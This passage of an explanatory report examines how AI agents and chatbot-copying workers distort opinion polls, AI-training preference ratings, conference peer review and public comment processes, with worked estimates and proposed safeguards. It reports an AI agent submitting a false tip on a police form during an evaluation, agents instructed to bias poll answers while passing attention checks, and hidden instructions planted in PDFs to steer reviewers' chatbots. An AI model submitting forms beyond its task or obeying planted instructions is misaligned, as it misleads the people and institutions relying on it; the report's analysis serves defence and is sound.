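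Planted answers are more dangerous when they affect many polls. Averaging several polls cancels most chance errors, which go in both directions, but not planted answers that all push the same way. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 people and added fewer than 30 answers to each of five. That moves the lead by about 2 points in each affected poll and 1 point in the average, which was enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie. The change in each poll would be too small to stand out. He adds that a single poll on a less popular issue can shape news coverage because there are few others to compare it with.

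The attacker must also get the agents into the poll. Suppose a panel has 100,000 active members and invites people at random. To supply 52 of 1,600 answers, the attacker would need to control about 3% of the members, or some 3,250 accounts. At the previous section's guess of $50 each, the accounts would cost over $160,000, although the attacker could use them again in later polls. The answers would cost $2.60 at Westwood's estimate of five cents each. The attacker would need far fewer accounts for surveys run through marketplaces or open links, because respondents can choose which of those surveys to enter. Westwood thinks polls that recruit people from randomly chosen addresses are probably immune.

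Agents run only to collect survey payments would distort a poll much less than agents planted to sway it. With no political instruction, Westwood's agent preferred the Democratic candidate for president in 2028 by 56% to 38%, although Democrats outnumbered Republicans by only about 3 points among the respondents it invented. If such agents made up 3% of a poll in a tied race, they would give the Democrat a lead of about half a point. When instructed to favour Republicans, the agent chose the Republican 97% of the time while still reporting its assigned party accurately. At the same 3% share, agents with that instruction would give the Republican a lead of nearly 3 points.

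### What weighting and screening would change

Pollsters weight their results by counting some respondents more than others, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting limits the effect of planted answers only when the AI agents skew the sample on one of those traits.

Suppose a survey's 1,000 human respondents split evenly between the two parties and all plan to vote as they did last time. An attacker adds 50 AI agents that support the Republican. If all 50 claim to have voted Republican last time, weighting by past vote shrinks the group of past Republican voters back to half of the sample, and the race is tied again. If 25 claim to have voted Republican and 25 Democratic, the two groups are already equal, so weighting changes nothing and the Republican leads by almost 5 points.

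Weighting can also help an attacker. Pollsters often get too few responses from young men or people without degrees, so they count each one more heavily. If agents claim to belong to a group whose answers count three times as much, 18 of them have about as much influence as 52 ordinary respondents.

Screening reduces the share of agents but can add its own bias. In the example at the start of this section, agents gave 5% of the answers and the survey reported 51.5% instead of 50%. Suppose a screen removes 90% of the agents and wrongly removes 3% of the people. If the removed people are typical, the error falls from 1.5 points to 0.2. If 80% of the removed people would have said yes, the survey reports 49.2%, which is 0.8 points too low.

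Each screen in Mercer's test moved the measured lead in the 2024 presidential race by at least 3 points. In a poll of average size, 52 planted answers would move the lead by about 3 points. Pollsters should therefore publish their results from before and after screening, so that readers can see how much screening changed them.

The US midterm elections in November 2026 were an early test of polling when capable agents were widely available. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock 2026) listed fake respondents among the reasons for caution. After the election, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter 2026) found that the polls generally got the direction right but understated the Democrats' advantage. Uninstructed agents like Westwood's would have overstated that advantage. Planted Republican answers could explain the error, but so could ordinary problems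 such as a wrong guess about who would vote. Comparing polls by how they recruited people would help separate these explanations, since planted answers should distort opt-in polls much more than polls that recruit from randomly chosen addresses.

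## Can human oversight of AI rely on paid online workers?

Paid online workers also help to build and check AI systems. Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, pays remote workers by the hour to label training data, write test prompts and grade answers for accuracy and grammar, according to Nieman Lab. Workers interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* also checked answers for violent content and health and safety violations. The trade is growing, and one supplier, Handshake, has reached nearly $1 billion in annualised AI-training revenue, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

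Researchers who test models often recruit from the same platforms as survey researchers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 58 did so to evaluate model output and 38 to train models. Some tests also need a human baseline, the score people get on the same task. *HUME* (2025), for example, gave nine language models the same items and instructions as its human annotators. Studies of persuasion and trust ask people whether an AI's argument changed their minds or they would follow its advice.

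### How a chatbot's preference becomes a human one

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences, and a worker who copies a chatbot can affect every later step:

1. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and the developer pays a worker to choose the better one.
2. The worker pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice. The developer records this as a human preference.
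3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that workers chose.
4. The developer trains the first model to write answers that score highly.

Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a plain one half the time, while a chatbot chooses it 90% of the time. If workers copy the chatbot on 20% of ratings, they will choose the flattering answer in 58% of all ratings (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%). In a survey, that would be an error of 8 points, but training a model on these ratings can magnify it.

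The usual reward model would score the flattering answer higher by ln(58/42), or 0.32. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by *e* to the power 0.32/β, where β sets how strongly the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour. A model that used to flatter half the time would do so 58% of the time with β at 1, and 96% of the time with β at 0.1. If workers copied only 5% of ratings, the figure at β = 0.1 would still be 69%.

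Real training is more complicated than this formula, and copied ratings have less effect where people clearly prefer one answer. If only 30% of people chose the flattering answer, workers would have to copy the chatbot on a third of ratings before the two answers were chosen equally often.

Asking several workers to rate each item doesn't necessarily help, because people who copy the same chatbot make the same mistakes. If 30% of workers copy and three workers vote on each item, at least two of the three will be copying on about 22% of items, so the chatbot's rating wins the vote on those items. The copied ratings also agree with one another, which makes the data look more reliable than it is.

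### Evidence from rating work

There seems to be no published estimate of how many training ratings come from chatbots, but contractors have said that some do. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, and one admitted using it. Mercor, which hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts ban language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

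A Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI output, even though contractors must install time-tracking software (Tangermann, 2026, *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*).

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes documents that *Inc.* magazine obtained about Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Contributors submitted gibberish and ChatGPT-written reasoning, and some who were caught came back by hiding their location. Scale said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

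This evidence shows that copying happens but not how often, since "tons" out of thousands could mean 1% or 20%, and the number caught depends on how hard reviewers look. AI is also not the only threat to the ratings. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A perfect AI detector would miss this, and each deliberately wrong choice cancels out an honest one.

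### What researchers saw in their own data

In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers said they had seen AI-written ones. The share of answers written by AI could be much lower. If 1% of answers had AI help, the rate Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, a researcher who collected 58 answers would have a 44% chance of receiving at least one such answer.

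People worried about the problem were probably more likely to take the survey, but some researchers may have missed cases. Among the researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen AI-written answers.

The table shows what made the 44 suspicious. They could name several signals.

| Signal | Researchers, of 44 |
|---|---|
| Style that looked like AI writing | 28 |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 |
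| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| Very similar answers from different workers | 14 |
| Chatbot-style formatting | 14 |
| Close match to known AI output | 13 |
| The worker admitted it | 9 |
| An automated detector | 5 |

Most of these signals come from the text, so they are useless when a worker only clicks on the better of two answers. The only remaining signals are speed, admissions and suspiciously similar choices.

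After finding AI-written answers, 25 researchers excluded them, 12 kept them with a label and 11 set them aside for separate analysis. Six kept them without labeling or separating them, so anyone who reuses those data sets will mistake the AI-written answers for human ones. Another 56 researchers had seen no AI-written answers, so they could not have removed any.

Forty-one of the 44 researchers had expected AI answers, and 31 of those had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. The paper's summary says that "half were unsure what precautions to take", but this refers to five of the ten who expected AI answers and took no precautions.

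### Reviewers who handed over their judgement

The data are better for peer review at machine-learning conferences, where researchers judge one another's papers. These reviewers are a useful comparison because they are specialists whom the organisers know by name, so they should be less likely than anonymous workers to have a chatbot do the work.

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) applied Pangram's detector to the reviews for the 2026 ICLR, a large conference that publishes its reviews. The detector classified 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. It labelled no reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated, so it rarely if ever mistakes purely human reviews for AI ones. But because these reviews predate ChatGPT, they can't show how often the detector classifies a person's review as fully AI-generated when a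 chatbot only polished it.

That second kind of error could be large. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's tool with a new detector on reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference.

| Detector | Fully AI | Written by a person, refined by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors found AI use in more than half of the reviews, but their estimates of how many reviewers let AI write the whole review differ about fivefold. The second figure is the important one for oversight, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up their criticism has still judged the paper.

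Fully human reviews had an average score of about 4.1 and fully AI-generated ones 4.4, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi argues that the averages would be the same if reviewers had used AI only to reword their own opinions, so some must also have let it judge the papers. That is plausible, but the gap could also arise because generous reviewers are more inclined to use AI, or because the two groups reviewed different papers. Comparing human and AI reviews of the same paper would rule out the last explanation.

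Delegation also reduces the number of independent opinions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviews tend to be similar and to cover a narrower range of views than human reviews. The average ICLR paper received about four reviews. If AI wrote 21% of all reviews and these were spread at random, about a fifth of papers had two or more AI reviews, which the organisers may have counted as separate opinions.

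Another conference, ICML, tested whether reviewers keep a promise not to use AI. For 2026, it banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to help understand papers and polish reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine. The organisers then hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any language model that read it to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance.

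*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports that 506 ICML reviewers who were barred from using AI submitted 795 reviews containing evidence of AI use. Fifty-one of them had used it in more than half of their reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to these reviewers.

The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those who had promised not to must have been higher. The hidden instruction also caught only careless cases, because a reviewer could remove it or rewrite the text, and the method was public knowledge for most of the review period. Some reviewers delegate to AI even when they have promised not to and their names are known. However, the hidden phrases show only that a model helped to write a review, not that it chose the score.

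### When a copied rating does harm

Developers and researchers also use AI ratings on purpose. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites one study in which ChatGPT-3.5 outperformed crowd workers but not trained annotators, and another in which GPT-4 outperformed both. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a finding that a model could replace 9% to 33% of manual labelling in software engineering without significantly changing agreement between raters, as long as its confidence determined which items it labelled.

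*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial in which another conference, AAAI, openly used AI to review its 2026 papers. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and organisers rated the AI reviews above human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. However, the AI misread some equations and tables and often failed to separate serious problems from minor ones.

When a question has a correct answer, workers who copy from a good chatbot may even improve the data. But the developer pays more than it would to get the same labels directly from the chatbot, and it doesn't know which model produced them.

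The harm is greater when the developer wants a human opinion that doesn't depend on any model. Preferences are the clearest case, since there is no correct answer for the chatbot to give, and safety labels are another. Models do worse on subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech and sarcasm, according to work cited in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026).

Copying can also distort tests of AI. Suppose people average 60% on an exam and a chatbot gets 90%. If a fifth of the human participants copy from the chatbot, the measured human baseline rises to 66%, and a new model that scores 64% will look worse than people even though it is better.

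The same thing happens when a developer compares an automated judge with human raters to decide whether to trust it. Suppose the judge agrees with people's own ratings 70% of the time. If workers copy a fifth of their ratings from the judge, measured agreement rises to 76%, which makes the judge look more trustworthy.

Workers who use a chatbot only for help fall between these cases. A worker who chooses an answer and then asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of the explanation has still given a human judgement, but one who reads the chatbot's answer first may not have. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment suggesting that people rely too much on AI suggestions, even wrong ones. A developer who wants to allow chatbot help could therefore record the worker's choice before showing the box for the written explanation.

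### Safeguards for rating work

The most obvious safeguard is to use known staff. One researcher in the community survey preferred a small in-house group and regular random checks of its answers. A developer also needs to know who is behind an account, since AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts for AI-training work. But the ICML reviewers broke the rules even though their identities were known. Known staff help most when they work under supervision, on computers without access to a chatbot. This costs more, so it makes most sense for baselines and safety labels, where a modest number of reliable judgements can be enough.

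The developer can also mix in items with known answers and repeat some of them later. Ordinary test items catch people who click at random or sabotage the work, but a good chatbot will pass them. To catch workers who copy a chatbot's answers, the developer needs items that trained people get right and current chatbots get wrong. If chatbots miss 80% of these items and careful workers miss 10%, a copier will miss about eight out of ten and a careful worker about one. The developer has to find new items whenever better models come out. Most preference questions have no known answer, so for those the check works only on pairs in which one answer is plainly worse.

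Zhang, Pang and colleagues offer a way to detect workers who copy a chatbot without knowing the correct answers. The developer has a chatbot label the items, then measures how often workers agree beyond what the chatbot's labels explain. Suppose the chatbot labels 100 comments toxic, and two careful workers each call 70 of them toxic. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on about 58, but because both are reacting to the same comments, they agree on 80. Each scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A worker who copies the chatbot calls all 100 toxic and agrees with a careful worker on 70, the same number expected if their choices were unrelated, and so scores zero.

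With 100 such comments, chance would typically move a score by about 0.06, so the copier stands out. With 20, it would move a score by about 0.14, and the developer couldn't be sure who was copying. The check therefore works much better on a worker's whole record than on one batch. Auditing by worker makes even more sense if a few people do most of the copying, as they did on Prolific.

The team tested the method on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats. It can fail if workers use a chatbot very different from the developer's, and it doesn't reliably detect workers who form an opinion and then mix it with the chatbot's. An honest worker who shares the chatbot's view on every item also scores zero. Workers with low scores should therefore rate a new batch under supervision, without a chatbot, before anyone decides whether to dismiss them.

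## Can the public still be heard online on how AI is governed?

Governments and AI companies also ask the public what AI should be allowed to do. They read opinion polls, invite comments on proposed rules, receive petitions and letters, and sometimes recruit people to discuss a question together. AI answers harm these channels in different ways, because some measure how many people hold a view and others are supposed to weigh the reasons people give.

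### Polls about AI

Nobody has to act on a poll, but each respondent represents many people. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a survey of 2,015 American adults in October, so each represented roughly 130,000 people. The main safeguard against fake respondents was Ipsos's use of its probability panel.

The survey also listed an AI service that doesn't exist, to find people who weren't paying attention. Ipsos removes anyone who picks it before handing over the data, so Epoch's data can't show how many respondents were careless. Until 1 December, the documentation said that no respondent had picked it, which was true only of the data left after those removals. The fake service is also unlikely to catch an AI agent, since Westwood's agent passed nearly all such questions.

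Other polls about AI use opt-in panels. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, had YouGov ask about 1,000 voters whether AI development should slow down or speed up, and 72% chose slower and 8% faster. If AI agents had given 5% of the answers and all chosen "faster", the result would have been 68% to 13%. A tie would have required agents to give 39% of the answers. Public caution about AI is not just a product of opt-in recruiting, because Pew also found a clear majority for caution when it asked a different question on its own probability panel in August 2024. In that survey, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far.

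Questions that split people evenly are easier to distort, especially yes-or-no questions. In Mercer's unscreened opt-in sample, 7% of respondents said yes to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions. If half the public wanted the government to license powerful AI models and those 7% all said yes, the poll would show 53.5% support.

Deleting respondents who paste in a chatbot's answer biases polls about AI *use*, because all of those respondents are AI users. Suppose half of all adults use AI each week, and a pollster deletes 4% of the sample for pasting from a chatbot. The measured share falls to 48%, so the cleaned data are less accurate than the raw data.

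People can also fake a poll without any respondents. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an unknown outfit called Median Strategies posted at least three polls and then admitted it had made them up. One showed Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead, and her campaign shared it. On the betting site Kalshi, the price of a bet on her rose from about 63 cents to 65 within fifteen minutes. The Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan says *The Guardian* traced the polls to one person. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes them as part of an "AI-enabled flood" of fabricated content, but Peoples and colleagues report no evidence that the polls' author used AI.

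*The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne, which collect polls, left these polls out because basic facts were missing, such as who ran the firm. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne acknowledged that plausible answers to her questions might have got them in. A chatbot could write such answers, along with a full questionnaire and tables. These polls were about elections, but anyone could invent one about AI regulation, and detectors that look for agents among respondents would not catch it because an invented poll has no respondents.

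### Comments on proposed rules

When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it must invite public comments and respond to the significant ones in the final version, according to the law blog Notice & Comment. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. One person's good objection can change a rule, and a thousand copies of it add no legal weight. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a joint comment on a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy about accuracy in AI systems, and its weight depends on its arguments.

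Reporters and politicians still treat the total number of comments as a vote. The best-known case is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 repeal of net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The repeal drew more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A broadband industry group paid for more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million opposing it, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million.

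The fake comments did not require a language model. The industry group spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, on marketing firms that copied names and addresses they already held. One firm used details stolen in a data breach. Westwood estimates that an AI can complete a whole survey for five cents. At that price, 8.5 million comments would cost about $425,000.

Until September 2026, it was even easier to inflate the comment count on regulations.gov, the site most federal agencies use for comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026) found in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that anyone who attached a file could say it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. They tested this on one docket (the file of documents for a proposed rule), and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

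| Docket | Comments received | Comments posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The researchers' own test |
| Safety order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably the loophole |
| Federal research grants and other awards | 496,606 | 164,654 | Probably the loophole |
| Protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The agency posts one copy of each mass letter |

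News reports gave the third docket half a million comments. The site's operator has removed the question, but the old totals are still there.

The number of posted comments is rising too. Marcum and Paine count an average of 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. This rise is poor evidence of AI use, because the first jump came before any capable chatbot existed and most comments come from a few dockets that attract organised campaigns.

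### Forged support in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the South Coast air district, which regulates pollution for much of greater Los Angeles, voted on fees for gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises "AI-powered" advocacy. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that agenda items usually get fewer than five comments. The district's security team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who answered, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

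Five replies are too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 emails was sent without permission. Even if those five were typical, the share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The district would have needed nearly 400 replies to estimate it to within five percentage points. It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick's tools help write individual letters instead of identical ones, and the company denies sending any email without consent.

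The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor who had threatened to sue. Nobody can show that the emails changed the two votes needed to pass the rules. State legislators later asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

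Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. An AI software company sent at least 85 letters opposing a phase-out of gas water heaters in the San Francisco Bay Area, and ten of the people named on the letters said they had not authorised them (Entangled Text, *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas*, 2026). SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials received a flood of apparently fake comments against renewable energy. A proposed federal rule on retirement savings drew nearly 12,000 supportive comments, some in the names of dead people (Raw Story, *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning*, August 2026), though nothing shows that AI wrote them.

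All these cases concern energy or pensions. Consultations on AI also draw many comments. The White House received more than 10,000 on its AI Action Plan in 2025, but there seems to be no published estimate of how many were forged or AI-written.

### Screening out AI text

Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). H.R. 9643, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would give every agency a year to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

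A text detector would be the wrong tool for screening public comments. Suppose a warehouse worker who writes little English tells a chatbot how her employer's scheduling software affects her, and sends the agency the letter it drafts. A detector would flag her comment, although it contains the kind of first-hand evidence that consultations exist to collect. The detector would also pass every forged net neutrality comment, because no AI wrote them. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* argues that AI might help people turn what they know into comments that are more likely to influence agencies. Without that help, lawyers and trade associations have a large advantage.

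Agencies need to know whether the named person agreed to send the comment. An agency could email each sender a link and count the comment only if the sender clicks it. That would have caught the comments sent in the names of the three people in southern California, if the addresses on the forms were theirs. A forger who invents both the person and the address would get through, but proof of personhood would stop that.

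The strongest defence of the present system is that the number of comments doesn't matter if officials weigh reasons, so 20,000 AI letters making one argument count as one argument. This defence is weaker for an elected board, whose members want to know how many voters are angry. It also depends on officials finding each argument. Reading 20,000 letters at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours, about half a year of one person's working time, and officials could easily miss a substantive comment from a tenant or an engineer.

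Someone who wants to delay a rule could also ask a model for 500 different technical objections, some based on invented studies, and officials would have to work out which were significant enough to need a reply. This seems a greater danger to consultations about AI than a fake majority, because officials' legal duty is to answer arguments.

Agencies have used AI for years to help them cope with public comments, according to Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania and is cited in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses a generative tool to analyse comments, and that former officials warn courts could overturn actions that relied on AI. Commenters could also manipulate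 such tools by hiding instructions in their text, as the ICML organisers did for reviewers' chatbots.

### A tip that nobody meant to send

An AI agent can send a false comment without anyone having planned it. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running its model Claude Haiku 4.5 on randomly selected web pages, with instructions to invent example tasks for each page and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

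The police didn't know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour and calls the impact of the known cases minimal. Fortune reports that a model also submitted forms to a government site, which Anthropic did not name, when it should have stopped before sending them.

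One tip can't show how common such submissions are, but it does show a weakness in defences that look for campaigns. Those defences rely on patterns, such as thousands of messages in one night or the same phrases under different names, and a single stray form has none. The spam filter caught this one, but a filter strict enough to catch every stray submission would also discard some genuine tips, and a police force can't easily tell how many it has lost.

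### Petitions and letters

Petitions are the only channel here in which numbers can have a formal effect. On the UK Parliament's site, the government replies to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers those that reach 100,000 for debate. Signers give a name and postcode and click a link in an email. Fake signatures do more damage when a petition is close to a threshold. For example, 1,000 fakes would bring a petition with 99,000 genuine signatures to 100,000.

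AI adds little to the faking of petitions, because a signature contains no writing and a scripted bot can submit it. The firms behind the industry's fake net neutrality comments had also produced more than 3.5 million fake signatures for letters and petitions to officials, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published the most famous petition about AI, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Early versions of the list of signatories included false names, such as Xi Jinping's, and the institute had to start checking names before adding them.

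Letters to legislators are more exposed, because staff used to take individually written letters more seriously than form letters for the effort they required, and chatbots have removed most of that effort. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* includes letters to elected officials and public comments among 50 such cases. The best evidence he cites concerns job applications. Cui, Dias and Ye studied 5 million cover letters on a freelancing site and found that the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 51% once applicants could use AI. Employers relied more on work history. A legislator's office could similarly give more weight to people who attend a meeting or whose address it can confirm, though that favours people with free time.

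### Deliberation

Some AI developers have asked groups of people what rules their models should follow. In October 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles and trained a small model on them. In tests, that model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did as well on language and maths.

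The participants came through PureSpectrum, a marketplace for survey respondents, and had to have some familiarity with AI. Gordon and colleagues found the worst data in such marketplaces. In 2023, AI agents that could take part unaided were not a realistic worry, but a repeat today would need better checks.

A few fake voters can matter more here than in a poll. The voting software, Polis, sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and a statement scores well only if every group supports it. This rule protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also lets a small group of fake voters block a statement. A simplified version of the score multiplies the groups' shares of agreement. If 90% of a group of 800 and 80% of a group of 200 support a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Fifty agents that join the large group and vote against the statement lower its score to 0.68. If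 they join the small group instead, that group's support falls to 64% and the score to 0.58. If the software puts the agents in a group of their own, they can push the score of any statement close to zero.

Later exercises have made it harder to take part under a false identity. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss generative AI in small groups by video. In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and picked about 450 of the people who replied to discuss how to keep online information trustworthy. OpenAI used a cheaper method in 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers and then revised some of its rules for the models.

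Random invitations keep out volunteers with a cause, and video makes it much harder for one person to hold several seats. Video calls exposed the click-farm workers posing as Americans on Mechanical Turk. But a genuine participant can still read out a chatbot's arguments on video. Someone who uses a chatbot to answer a survey changes one response, while someone who uses one in a ten-person discussion may also change nine other people's minds, and AI comments were unusually persuasive in the Zurich researchers' Reddit experiment.
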